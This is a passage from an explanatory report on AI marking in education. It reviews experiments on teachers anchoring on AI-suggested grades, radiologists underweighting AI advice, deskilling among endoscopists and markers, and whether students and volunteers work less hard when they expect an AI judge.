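It therefore matters whether the researchers had planned to separate harsh from generous errors. The trial's public registry entry, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, and does not mention the direction of the error. The researchers may have recorded that part of the plan in the registry information that the public can't see. Still, the result for harsh errors should be treated as provisional until somebody replicates it.

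#### What the experiment leaves uncertain

The experiment can't show how much the suggested 5 influenced teachers' marks, because every teacher saw a suggested mark. Without one, some might still have given 3 or 4 to a student with one correct part out of five, out of kindness or to reward effort. The large gaps are consistent with anchoring but don't prove that it was the cause.

Each teacher also marked just one short exercise, and no real student's result depended on it. An essay has no list of right answers, so a wrong mark is harder to notice. Goulas and colleagues accept that the uncertainty, time pressure and tiredness of real marking might make teachers rely on AI more or judge more independently.

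The effect for harsh marks was clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those who taught humanities and those who rated their own technical skills highly. It was close to zero in the comparison groups. A clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another does not establish that the groups differ. Some of the confidence intervals overlap, and the paper advises caution. Monash Business School's account nonetheless emphasises the contrast, and quotes Megalokonomou's worry that those promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. The humanities result would matter most for essay marking if other researchers confirmed it.

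The main effect is better supported than the explanation for it. After giving their marks, teachers rated whoever had suggested the 5 on ability, responsibility and three other qualities. Goulas and colleagues calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73 per cent of the effect for harsh marks and perceived responsibility for about 47 per cent (the two overlap, so they add up to more than 100). They infer that teachers took an AI's harshness as a sign of competence.

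Yet teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and the generous cases. The difference was smaller when the mark was harsh, apparently because teachers rated the colleague lower for harsh marks than for generous ones, while their ratings of the AI stayed the same. An alternative explanation is therefore that teachers were readier to overrule a harsh colleague because they thought less of that colleague. The ratings can't settle this, particularly as teachers gave them after marking and may have been justifying their decisions. The effect of the label doesn't depend on either explanation, because the researchers assigned labels at random.

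The same teachers were not keen on AI marking. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0, and their average rating of its ethical acceptability was −1.3. People can apparently follow a machine's recommendation without thinking highly of it, as the students in Skitka's flight simulation did.

The results are worrying given the errors AI makes. AI tends to mark strong essays too low, and the Greek teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought AI had given them. AI also tends to mark weak essays too high, and the teachers corrected generous marks least of all. If markers treat essays the same way, a human check would leave much of the compression at both ends of the scale.

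### When experts give AI too little weight

Other experiments have found the opposite problem, that experts make too little use of an AI's advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays to diagnose, sometimes with an AI system's predictions and sometimes without. Accuracy was measured against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average.

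When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their estimates were about 18 per cent closer to them. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how each radiologist combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. Someone who combined the two perfectly would give each a weight of 1, but the radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.87 and the AI's prediction a weight of 0.26.

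These weights apply to odds, so they aren't comparable with the weight of advice. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of disease (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI provides separate evidence that should multiply those odds by four. The odds should then be even, a probability of 50 per cent. With weights of 0.87 and 0.26, the radiologist reaches only about 30 per cent.

The radiologists made a second mistake that partly worked in the other direction. They treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If a radiologist and the AI respond to the same shadow, their readings are not two independent pieces of evidence. A marker could make the same mistake with an essay that has an impressive opening. She thinks it is worth 68, sees that the software also suggests 68, and becomes more certain, although both may have been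 responding to the opening.

Giving the AI too little weight would only have reduced its benefit, but the radiologists also misjudged how much its evidence added to their own, so seeing its predictions sometimes made them less accurate. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that disease was absent, and fell when its prediction was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but made those who were already confident that nothing was wrong less accurate. A revised version of the paper (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses a different estimation method but still concludes that radiologists underweight AI and treat its evidence as independent of their own.

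The best-known form of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described in 2015. Their participants avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it was better than the human alternative. Other researchers have found algorithm appreciation, in which people follow advice more readily when they think it comes from an algorithm. The radiologists fit neither description well. Only 16 per cent of them thought the AI was inaccurate, so most gave it too little weight without actively distrusting it.

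Under-reliance matters in marking because AI marks may sometimes be better than a human marker's, as the results on double-marked GCSE English essays suggest. If that holds for other essays, a marker who routinely overrode such a model could make marking less consistent. A marker at Manchester Metropolitan, where AI agreed least with the markers, would have much better reason to trust her own judgement. The right weight for a suggestion therefore depends on the course, the task and the model, and a marker usually has no measurements to base it on.

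### When each pattern appears

Comparing the experiments suggests some of the conditions under which people rely on AI too much or too little, but only roughly, because the participants, tasks and measures all differed.

How much a suggestion sways people probably depends partly on how thoroughly they do the work themselves. The radiologists examined every X-ray and took about 4 per cent longer when they had the AI's predictions. They had strong views of their own and gave them most of the weight. Skitka's students, by contrast, could leave some of their monitoring to the automated aid. Institutions usually adopt AI marking to save time, so their markers may end up more like the students than the radiologists.

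Time pressure can increase reliance on AI. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the ten-second limit raised the weight people gave the AI's prediction from 0.41 to 0.48. People reversed right answers in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the limit, but the limit raised the average error in those reversals from 19 to 28 percentage points. Rosbach and colleagues also cite an experiment on predicting students' performance, in which people under time pressure moved less far from the AI's suggestion. Research on other tasks is mixed, and in one study people relied on automation less when time was short. Markers' time pressure comes from a long pile of essays, which a countdown on each image only loosely resembles.

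Experience offers some protection, but not reliably, so a university can't assume that its senior markers are immune. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. In Greece, however, teaching experience made no significant difference, and in a later analysis of the radiology data, radiologists' characteristics did not predict whether AI would help them.

A marker's confidence after seeing a suggested mark is a particularly poor guide to how well she has judged the essay. Pathologists who had been confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, but those who felt confident while using it relied on it more. Agreement with the AI may itself make people feel surer, so a marker may feel certain only because the suggestion matched her own mark.

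The form of the advice may matter too. The radiologists saw probabilities, so they could tell when the AI was uncertain, and they had studied 50 examples of its output beforehand. The Greek teachers saw only a mark of 5 out of 10, with no sign of how reliable it was. No experiment here varied these features on their own, so their effect on markers is a guess. Probabilities and training are also not enough, since the radiologists had both and still combined the evidence badly.

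The same group of people can rely on AI too much in some cases and too little in others. The pathologists rarely changed their answers to agree with the AI, but when they did, they more often abandoned a right answer than corrected a wrong one. The radiologists gave the AI little weight, but this did not protect them from its uncertain predictions. Telling markers to trust AI less, or more, is therefore not enough. They need to know which suggestions to reject, and for an essay that requires their own judgement. Institutions can try to secure that judgement by changing the order in which markers work, but markers also need to keep the expertise to make it.

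### Trials that could fill the gaps

Two registered trials would test what the Greek experiment could not. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a plan to recruit 1,500 teachers and randomly assign them to mark with no suggestion, with an AI's suggested grade, or with the same grade and a short explanation. Some of the suggestions will be wrong. The group without a suggestion would show how teachers mark when no suggested grade influences them, and the wrong suggestions would show whether an explanation helps teachers tell good advice from bad or merely makes all advice more persuasive.

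*Teacher Biases and AI* (2026) describes a planned trial in which 3,000 teachers will each mark one real handwritten script. The researchers will vary the student's name at random to test whether it affects the mark. A third of the teachers will have no AI, a third an ordinary chatbot, and a third an assistant set up to give either fair or harsh guidance. The last group could show whether the Greek result for harsh marks holds when teachers consult a working AI system instead of reading a label.

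The registry lists no results for the trial of explanations, which was due to end in January 2026. The trial of student names was due to run until July 2026, and in August Monash Business School still described research on AI and teachers' biases as a future project. But the registry does not reliably show what researchers have published. Its entry for the Greek experiment still read "In development" after the paper had appeared.

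## How markers lose expertise when they mark less

A marker needs to know what a 75 looks like to reject an AI's suggested 67, and she learned that by marking. Using AI leaves her less marking to do. This may lead to deskilling, in which people lose an ability, or never acquire it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. Experienced markers could get out of practice, and new markers could start their careers without learning what the grades mean. A department's shared standard could also drift towards the AI's, even if everyone still marks carefully.

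Judging by the published warnings, nobody has measured this loss of expertise in markers. Williamson and OPRAISE both treat it as a risk, but neither reports a test of markers' unaided judgement before and after they began using AI. The concern is based on how markers learn, an old argument about automation, and studies of doctors.

### How markers learn a standard

D. Royce Sadler, an Australian assessment researcher, argued in the 1980s that teachers' knowledge of standards is mostly tacit, meaning that they can recognise good work more easily than they can define it. He called this "guild knowledge", a phrase that *You can see the quality in front of your eyes* also uses when discussing academic standards. Newcomers learn it as they would in a craft guild, by working alongside people who already have it.

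Written criteria can't replace experience of marking, because markers still have to interpret them. In *Investigating assessment judgement in higher education*, Bloxham also reports the objection of Sadler and later writers that general wording hides complexity. Suppose the criteria for a First require "critical engagement with the literature". A new lecturer can't tell from those words how critical a second-year student needs to be. She finds out when she gives an essay 72 and a colleague who has marked the course for ten years says it deserves 64, because the student repeats other people's objections without weighing them. After a few dozen essays and several such disagreements, she can place the next essay without relying much on the wording.

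There is little empirical research on how university teachers learn to mark. The few studies emphasise informal learning from colleagues, particularly through moderation and debate. Exam boards organise the same kind of learning more formally when they standardise examiners. Williamson describes these examiners as communities of practice, groups whose members learn a craft by doing it together. She thinks marks currently take their meaning from that shared process.

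Markers in these communities don't fully agree. Bloxham notes a lack of evidence that markers share an understanding of standards, and plenty of evidence that their marking is unreliable. Markers discover their disagreements by arguing over scripts, which they can only do if they have read them, so AI marking could leave more of those disagreements undiscovered.

Marking also teaches staff about their own teaching. A lecturer who finds that 30 of her 80 students have confused correlation with cause knows which lecture to rewrite. According to OPRAISE, this contact with students' thinking supports teaching, tutoring, and the design of courses and assessments. Williamson describes a similar benefit for schools, where teachers who work as examiners each summer take what they learn back to their classrooms. Software could count the errors in 80 essays faster than the lecturer could, and might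 find a pattern that she missed. But it would be less likely to show her how the students became confused, which she would see by following their reasoning. It is not known how much this improves teaching. OPRAISE's evidence on this point comes from focus groups that included 14 staff, not from any measure of their teaching.

### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a paper about the people who supervise automated industrial processes. She argued that engineers automate a process partly because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but that they can't automate everything. They leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails.

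Automation makes both monitoring and taking over harder. People monitor badly when almost nothing happens because they can't stay alert for long. Taking over requires skill at running the process by hand, which fades without use. The operator's knowledge suffers too, because people recall what they use often, and they learn whether their ideas are right by acting on them and seeing what happens. Failures also tend to occur in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than usual from an operator whose skill has faded. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which fail least often, may need the greatest investment in training.

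A marker who approves an AI's marks is in a similar position. Her main job is to catch the essays that the software gets wrong, which include the strongest and weakest work. Suppose one essay in 30 is brilliant but unconventional. A marker who reads 150 essays a year will see about five of these. If she reads only a sample of 15 a year, she will see one every two years on average, and will have had little recent practice in recognising such work.

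The comparison with industry isn't exact. An operator may have only minutes to prevent an accident, while a marker has time to reread a difficult essay or ask a colleague. But no alarm sounds when a mark is wrong, as one usually does when a plant is failing, so a marker could lose some of her skill without her or anyone else noticing.

### The case of the tired marker

Markers get tired, so more marking is not always better practice. Sarpong (2026), in *AI no substitute for human judgement*, argues that working memory is limited. By the fortieth script, he writes, an examiner has moved from analysis to mental shortcuts and gives shallower feedback than on the fifth. Sarpong, who teaches financial planning in South Africa, would let AI check calculations and compare answers with the rubric. The academic would then edit the feedback and adjudicate.

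Sarpong gives no data for the fortieth script, and "guaranteed" overstates the decline he describes. But his general point that human marking is inconsistent and software does not tire is reasonable. A marker who skims the last 30 scripts in a pile probably isn't learning much from them either.

Under Sarpong's remedy, the academic who adjudicates needs the judgement that she developed by marking line by line, but she would do less of it, which puts her in the position of Bainbridge's supervisor. Sarpong also calls language models "flawless" at mapping facts against a rubric, whereas AlGhamdi found that Claude gave credit for definitions that students had not applied to the question. Sarpong concedes that the arrangement might save little time. If the aim isn't to save time, a department could also reduce fatigue by giving each marker fewer scripts a day.

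### What happened to endoscopists

The closest measurements come from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools now highlight suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021, and from then on it switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

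The researchers compared unaided examinations from about three months before the tool arrived with unaided examinations from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate.

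Other things also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the study has no record of how long they spent looking. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, though for age they only separated patients under 60 from the rest.

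The results with AI are another reason for caution. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still below the unaided rate before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had made doctors worse at working unaided. But the same figures could arise if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, or if doctors were rushing both with and without AI.

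*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling and treats this one as an early signal. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) then looked for the effect in Norway and did not find it. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This is a rougher measure than counting adenomas because it relies on the doctor's estimate of size.

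| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI arrived or was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's unaided results changed significantly, but this does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 per cent to roughly 23, almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors gained experience over about a year and a half, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did no more than 25 examinations in the last phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites a study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring evidence, because unaided detection held up after AI was introduced. But that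 study lasted three years, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that growing experience could also explain its result.

The two main studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. In marking, the Polish case resembles a lecturer who uses AI on one module and marks another by hand, and the Norwegian case resembles a department that abandons AI marking.

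#### How far the comparison holds for marking

Experienced doctors are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think that people who rely on AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. If that happened, the doctors' attention declined more than their knowledge, and a marker with the same problem might recover quickly.

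Markers are also used to long gaps. English examiners mark for a few weeks each summer, and standardisation brings them back to the standard before they begin. A break evidently doesn't ruin an experienced examiner's marking, provided that somebody has maintained the standard she returns to.

Other differences suggest that the risk is greater in marking. The colonoscopy tool only draws attention to particular spots, and the doctor still has to inspect the whole bowel. An AI marking system supplies a finished mark, so the marker can skip the reading. The Polish doctors also did almost half of their later examinations without AI, while some markers might do no unaided marking at all. And a hospital can track its doctors' detection rates because a laboratory can confirm that a growth is an adenoma, but there is no equivalent test of whether an essay deserves 75. The colonoscopy studies make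 it plausible that markers would lose some skill, but they can't be used to estimate how much.

### New markers who never acquire the standard

Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The academics who check AI marks today similarly learned to mark without AI. But a doctoral student who starts by reviewing AI marks sees a mark and several fluent paragraphs of comment before she has learned to form her own view. She has no earlier ability to lose, so a before-and-after study like the Polish one would not detect a problem. Researchers would have to compare her with someone who had learned without AI.

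AI might equally help her learn. She could mark practice essays before seeing the marks experts gave them, and the AI could then show her the difference and discuss it with her. Software could do this with hundreds of essays, where a busy colleague might manage ten. Williamson also thinks automated marking could benefit teaching if institutions systematically involved teachers in thinking about what an assessment is meant to measure.

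Studies of trainee doctors give mixed support. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so individual talent could easily account for the difference. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After they stopped using it, almost none of this gain remained once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each examination, so it is unclear whether they learned from the AI.

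A new marker learns the department's standard if the marks she is taught to match come from experienced colleagues, but if they come from the AI, she learns a scale on which few essays earn very high or very low marks.

The same difficulty affects the use of AI to check human marks. OPRAISE's advisory board wanted people to interpret disagreements between the two, not let the AI settle them. A marker who gave an essay 75 and learns that the AI gave it 67 has to reconsider the essay and find reasons for her mark, much as she would if a colleague disagreed. This could sharpen an experienced marker's judgement. But because AI marks strong essays too close to the middle of the range, many disagreements over the best work will reflect the AI's error. A novice who keeps seeing them may conclude that she is too generous and stop giving high marks.

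### Standards that drift towards the AI's

A department's standard depends partly on the marks it has already given. Markers look at last year's essays to remember what a First looks like, and new staff learn the standard from them. If AI suggestions influenced last year's marks, those suggestions also influence this year's standard.

This could build up over several years. Suppose a department would give a certain kind of essay 75, the AI always suggests 67, and markers move 30 per cent of the way from their own view to the suggestion, as people typically do with advice. In the first year the essay gets 72.6. If that becomes the markers' new starting point, it gets about 70.9 in the second year and 69.7 in the third, and is no longer a First. The markers might agree with one another throughout, so internal moderation would not detect the drift. External examiners and staff who remember earlier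 standards could slow or stop it, and nobody has shown that it happens at this rate or at all.

Williamson has the opposite concern, that a standard might stop changing when it should. A system trained on marked scripts reproduces examiners' judgement at one moment, but subjects change, and so does what their teachers value. An approach that once seemed original in a history essay may now be routine. Examiners adjust to such changes, but the system would go on applying the older view to new work.

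A general-purpose language model brings a different risk, because its owner may update it without notice. The department's standard could then change between terms without anyone in the department deciding to change it.

A model's stability is also an advantage, because human markers can become more generous over the years without realising it. A department could run a fixed version of a model on old and new essays and see whether the relationship between its marks and the human ones had changed. A change would be a useful warning, but people who knew the subject would still have to read the essays and decide whether students had improved or markers had become more generous.

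### Why it may be hard to go back

OPRAISE warns that if AI marking turned out badly, a university could find it difficult to return to human marking once staffing and investment had shifted. A university that had budgeted five minutes for each essay instead of twenty, and hired accordingly, would need more staff time as well as a change of policy. Some staff in OPRAISE's focus groups already suspected that universities would use AI to cut jobs. Wheeler (2025), in *AI, Assessment, and the Automation of Judgement*, uses "deskilling" partly in this economic sense. He argues that institutions that invest in consistent, efficient systems may come to value the slow work of judgement less. He offers no data, but an institution could devalue that work before any marker had lost her skill.

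The university would also find it harder to discover that something had gone wrong, because checking a new model requires marks from people who have judged the work without AI. Schneider and colleagues, whom Williamson cites, recommend checking automated marking of short answers again for every exam, but admit that the human marking this requires takes away much of the benefit. That marking would also keep some people in practice, so a university that cut it to save money would lose that practice as well as its evidence of how well the AI marks.

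The problem is more urgent for exam boards, which must publish results on a fixed date. Williamson warns that losing expertise would leave live marking vulnerable, because a board needs people who can judge the system's output critically when it malfunctions. Preventing this would mean giving large numbers of teachers regular experience of assessment in some other way, and she doubts that such an arrangement would last. Boards now pay teachers to mark because they can't produce results without them. If the same experience became professional development, schools might give it a lower priority, and the funding might disappear once the initial enthusiasm faded.

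## How students respond when they believe no person reads their work

AI marking may change how students work as well as how staff mark. A student who learns that software will mark her essay may put less effort into it because she thinks nobody will read it. She may also write it to suit what she thinks the software rewards. The comments she gets back may help her more or less than a lecturer's would.

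If a student's next essay is worse after AI marking, her lecturer can't easily tell whether the comments were unhelpful or she stopped trying because no person would read her work. Better software could improve the comments, but it wouldn't help a student who has stopped trying for that reason. Many researchers ask students what they think of AI marking, but their answers may be a poor guide to how hard those students work.

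### What students say about AI marking

OPRAISE held nine focus groups with a total of 11 students and 14 staff. Participants described a "social contract" between students and academics, a shared expectation of respect, fairness and mutual support, and saw assessment as central to it. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. One at Manchester Metropolitan imagined somebody working hard on an essay, getting terrible feedback from AI, and feeling that the work "hasn't been received by anyone of importance". A Cambridge student said that hearing a lecturer talk about your work almost inspires you to try harder.

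These remarks suggest why students might disengage, but eleven students discussing a possible future can't show how many would. Some of the hostility may not be about AI. Students already doubted that university was good value for money, and staff already suspected universities of exploiting both staff and students for profit. OPRAISE concluded that AI magnified this distrust. Some participants also thought that "a specialised marking tool" would inspire more confidence than "AI marking", so the answers partly depend on the wording.

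Larger studies have had similar results. *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) cites research from South Africa and South Korea in which students distrusted AI as a marker. The University of Southampton's staff guide, *GenAI-assisted marking*, records students' worries that AI would limit their contact with tutors and make their learning less personal.

Students are less wary of AI comments they have asked for. In a 2025 survey of nearly 7,000 students at four Australian universities, Henderson, Bearman and colleagues found that students rated AI feedback about as helpful as teachers' feedback, but only about six in ten thought it trustworthy, compared with nine in ten for teachers' feedback. A student who finds a chatbot's extra comments useful may still object to it deciding her mark.

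*Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) reports that Nazaretsky and colleagues found students rated the same feedback less favourably once they learned that AI had written it. In Morris and Maes' own experiment, however, people who thought a person had written their feedback rated it no more helpful than people who thought AI had, even where the two groups differed in how long they worked.

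### Whether people work less hard for an AI judge

In the largest experiment on effort, reported in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 American volunteers to write a message encouraging donations to a food bank. They told some, chosen at random, that a group of people would evaluate the message, and told others that an AI algorithm would. They also offered some volunteers pay that depended on the rating, and secretly timed the writing.

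| Average writing time | People evaluate | AI evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| No performance pay | 294 seconds | 287 seconds |
| Performance pay | 336 seconds | 313 seconds |

The 7-second gap without pay could easily be due to chance. The gap with pay, about 7 per cent, also falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.09, or 0.07 after adjusting for the volunteers' characteristics).

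Abel and colleagues had planned in advance to compare volunteers who cared more about the cause with those who cared less. They asked how highly the government should prioritise food shortages and split the sample at the median answer. Among the less committed half, expecting AI reduced writing time by 36 seconds without pay and 40 seconds with pay, or 12 to 14 per cent. It had no detectable effect among the more committed half. If students react similarly, AI marking would do little harm to those who love the subject and more to those taking a module only because it is compulsory.

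Volunteers who spent less time writing did not clearly produce worse messages. An extra 162 seconds of writing was associated with a quality rating only 0.08 standard deviations higher, and across all the volunteers the messages written for AI were at most slightly worse. Reduced effort could lower quality more in essays, because extra time can improve an essay's argument more than it can improve a short appeal. That is a guess, because the experiment didn't involve long pieces of writing.

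The volunteers thought AI was worse than people at identifying effective messages, by about one point on a scale from 0 to 10. This doubt statistically accounted for about a quarter of the lost effort among the less committed volunteers. If students make less effort because they think the software can't recognise good work, a university might persuade some of them to work harder by showing them evidence of its accuracy. That would do less to recover the other three quarters of the lost effort, which Abel and colleagues attribute partly to a loss of motivation when a machine judges the work. The researchers also told some volunteers, truthfully, that the AI had instructions to judge how sympathetic and relatable a message was. These volunteers believed this but didn't work any harder.

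A week later the volunteers learned whether their message had rated above or below the median, and could write a campaign slogan for no extra money. Among the unpaid volunteers rated below the median, those evaluated by AI spent about 20 per cent less time on the slogan than those evaluated by people. Among those rated above it, there was no significant difference. A student starting her next essay after a poor mark is in a similar position, although writing a slogan takes about a minute and an essay takes much longer.

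### More words, less time

In another experiment, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026, *When an AI Judges Your Work*) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs, with a dollar's bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30 per cent. Workers who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote more than those who expected a graduate student, 251 characters on average compared with 229, and took less time, 85 seconds compared with 94.

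The time difference came from pasting. People who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions pasted text into 20.1 per cent of them, compared with 10.4 per cent for people who expected a human judge. Among pasted captions, and among typed ones, the time did not depend on which judge people expected.

Almog and colleagues conclude that AI assessment lowers quality, but their evidence is mixed. They had ChatGPT and three graduate students grade every caption out of 9. ChatGPT gave slightly higher grades to the captions written for a human judge, 6.32 compared with 6.05. The graduate students slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, 5.07 compared with 4.97. The captions written for a human have higher grades from both ChatGPT and the students only after an adjustment for length, which in effect compares captions of the same length.

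Adjusting for caption length is questionable because who people expected to judge their work affected how much they wrote. Longer captions tended to earn higher grades, so the adjustment removes one of the ways expecting ChatGPT improved the work. A manager who hired these people would receive the unadjusted captions and would probably not notice any difference in quality.

### Evidence from students

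Believing that AI rather than a person would grade their work had no apparent effect on students' writing in a small American experiment. Governale, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Undergraduates' Writing Styles Do Not Vary By Perceived Human or AI Grader*, had 110 undergraduates write a short piece modelled on the essay in the ACT, a college entrance test. Coders then compared the ideas, development, organisation and language in the work of students who expected a human grader and those who expected AI.

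This study tested the right population on nearly the right task, so it deserves attention even though it is a conference poster whose abstract gives no figures. The sample was too small to settle much. Abel and colleagues found an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation among less committed volunteers. An experiment with two groups of 55 would detect a difference of that size only about one time in four. A short test in a research session also gives students little opportunity to disengage, since they can't put off the work until the night before or skip the reading.

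A human marker may not be much of an audience either. In 1989 Cohen and Riel reported an experiment in which two classes of Israeli seventh-graders wrote two essays on the same topic, one for their teacher to grade and one for pupils of their own age in other countries. The essays for other pupils were more fluent, better organised and clearer. Both sets of essays had human readers, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about AI. But it suggests that students write better when they have something to tell a reader than when they are only showing a marker what they can do. Students may already feel that nobody reads their essays when a lecturer skims them for a grade, in which case they would lose less from AI marking than the focus groups imply.

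### Believing in a human reader

Morris and Maes tried to isolate the effect of belief by using the same language model, with the same instructions, to write all the feedback. They gave 148 adults an online tutorial in creative coding, which means writing short programs that draw pictures. One group knew that the feedback came from AI and got it after five seconds. A second group also knew this but waited 60 seconds. The rest waited 60 seconds too, but the researchers told them that a human teaching assistant had written the feedback. The two waiting times matter because in real courses AI comments arrive at once and human comments take days, so an ordinary comparison can't separate the effect of the source from the effect of the wait.

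People who believed there was a human assistant spent 948 seconds on each part of the tutorial, 28 per cent more than the 741 seconds spent by those who waited for AI feedback. The difference (p = 0.013) missed the stricter threshold of 0.01 that Morris and Maes had set in advance because they were testing five outcomes. The first group's programs were not significantly longer or more complex.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the main analysis leaves out 23 of the 50 people who were told about a human assistant, because they did not believe it. It keeps the people in the AI groups who would have doubted the same story. The 27 believers may therefore have been more trusting or enthusiastic to begin with. Morris and Maes found no prior differences between believers and disbelievers in age, coding experience or attitudes to AI, but they could only check what they had measured. They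 also asked about belief at the end, when people who had enjoyed the tutorial may have been more willing to believe that a person had given the feedback.

The effect disappears when the analysis includes the people who didn't believe that a human had read their work. If times varied about as much in every group, the reported effect sizes imply that these people spent roughly 500 seconds on each part. The average for all 50 people told that a human had read their work is then about 740 seconds, almost the same as for the group that waited for AI. Being told this may have encouraged those who believed it and discouraged those who didn't, or believers and disbelievers may have differed in how hard they would have worked anyway.

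Participants who didn't believe a person had written their feedback wrote simpler programs than those who knew from the start that AI was responding. About a quarter of the disbelievers said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7 to 10 per cent of the other groups. If disbelief caused this, lecturers who send out AI comments under their own names are taking a risk. Morris and Maes suggest that feedback openly attributed to AI may be safer than human feedback that students don't find credible. Students who know their lecturer would presumably be less suspicious than strangers on the internet, at least until they discovered that she had presented AI comments as her own.

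All the groups gave similar answers when asked whether somebody was paying attention to their work and would judge it, but believers reported more interest and enjoyment than disbelievers. This fits the Cambridge student's remark about inspiration better than the idea that students work hard because they fear getting caught out, though these findings rest on single survey questions.

People who waited 60 seconds for AI feedback wrote more complex programs than people who got it after five seconds. This was the only result on effort or output to pass the stricter threshold in the planned comparisons, and it was unrelated to who wrote the feedback. Morris and Maes think the pause may have given people time to reflect. AI feedback is often promoted for its speed, so the effect of a delay would be worth testing with essays.

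### Useful comments from software

Even if students prefer a human reader, AI comments might help them enough to make up for it. Without a word limit, the models in OPRAISE wrote three to eight times as much feedback as the human markers. When the researchers made the AI and human feedback the same length, the focus groups struggled to tell them apart. Once they knew the source, they disagreed about which was better. Some liked long, detailed comments, and others found them off-putting.

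AI comments are evidently good enough that students don't recognise them on sight, so a lecturer's comments may not be enough to convince a student that a person has read her essay. Students' beliefs about who reads their work could still matter, because a university may have announced that it uses AI marking.

In *Response to Assessment Feedback*, Lipnevich and Smith (2008) tested whether students learn less from comments they attribute to a computer. In a real course, 464 college students wrote an essay. Some received detailed feedback they thought came from their instructor, some received detailed feedback they thought came from a computer, and the rest received none. Detailed feedback was strongly related to improvement in essay scores, and Morris and Maes report that students improved whether they thought it came from the instructor or the computer. The comments worked best without a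 grade or praise attached.

The quality of feedback matters whoever provides it. In a meta-analysis that Lipnevich and Smith review, Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback usually improved performance but made it worse in about a third of cases. A university could therefore help its students by replacing a lecturer's "good, but more depth needed" with specific advice from AI, even if some resented the source.

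The students in this experiment were improving a draft they had already written, so the results show that they would use a computer's advice, but not that they would have worked as hard on the first draft if they had expected only a computer to read it. The same limitation applies to a meta-analysis by Kaliisa and colleagues, cited by Morris and Maes. It combined 41 studies and found no significant overall difference in learning between AI and human feedback, though students tended to prefer human feedback.

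AI can also improve feedback while a person still reads the work. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, ran a randomised trial in a large introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Teaching assistants wrote some of the feedback with AI suggestions and some without. Students who received the AI-assisted feedback revised their essays better. Since a person read every essay, the benefit came from better comments and is not evidence for marking by AI alone.

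### The Brazilian school experiment

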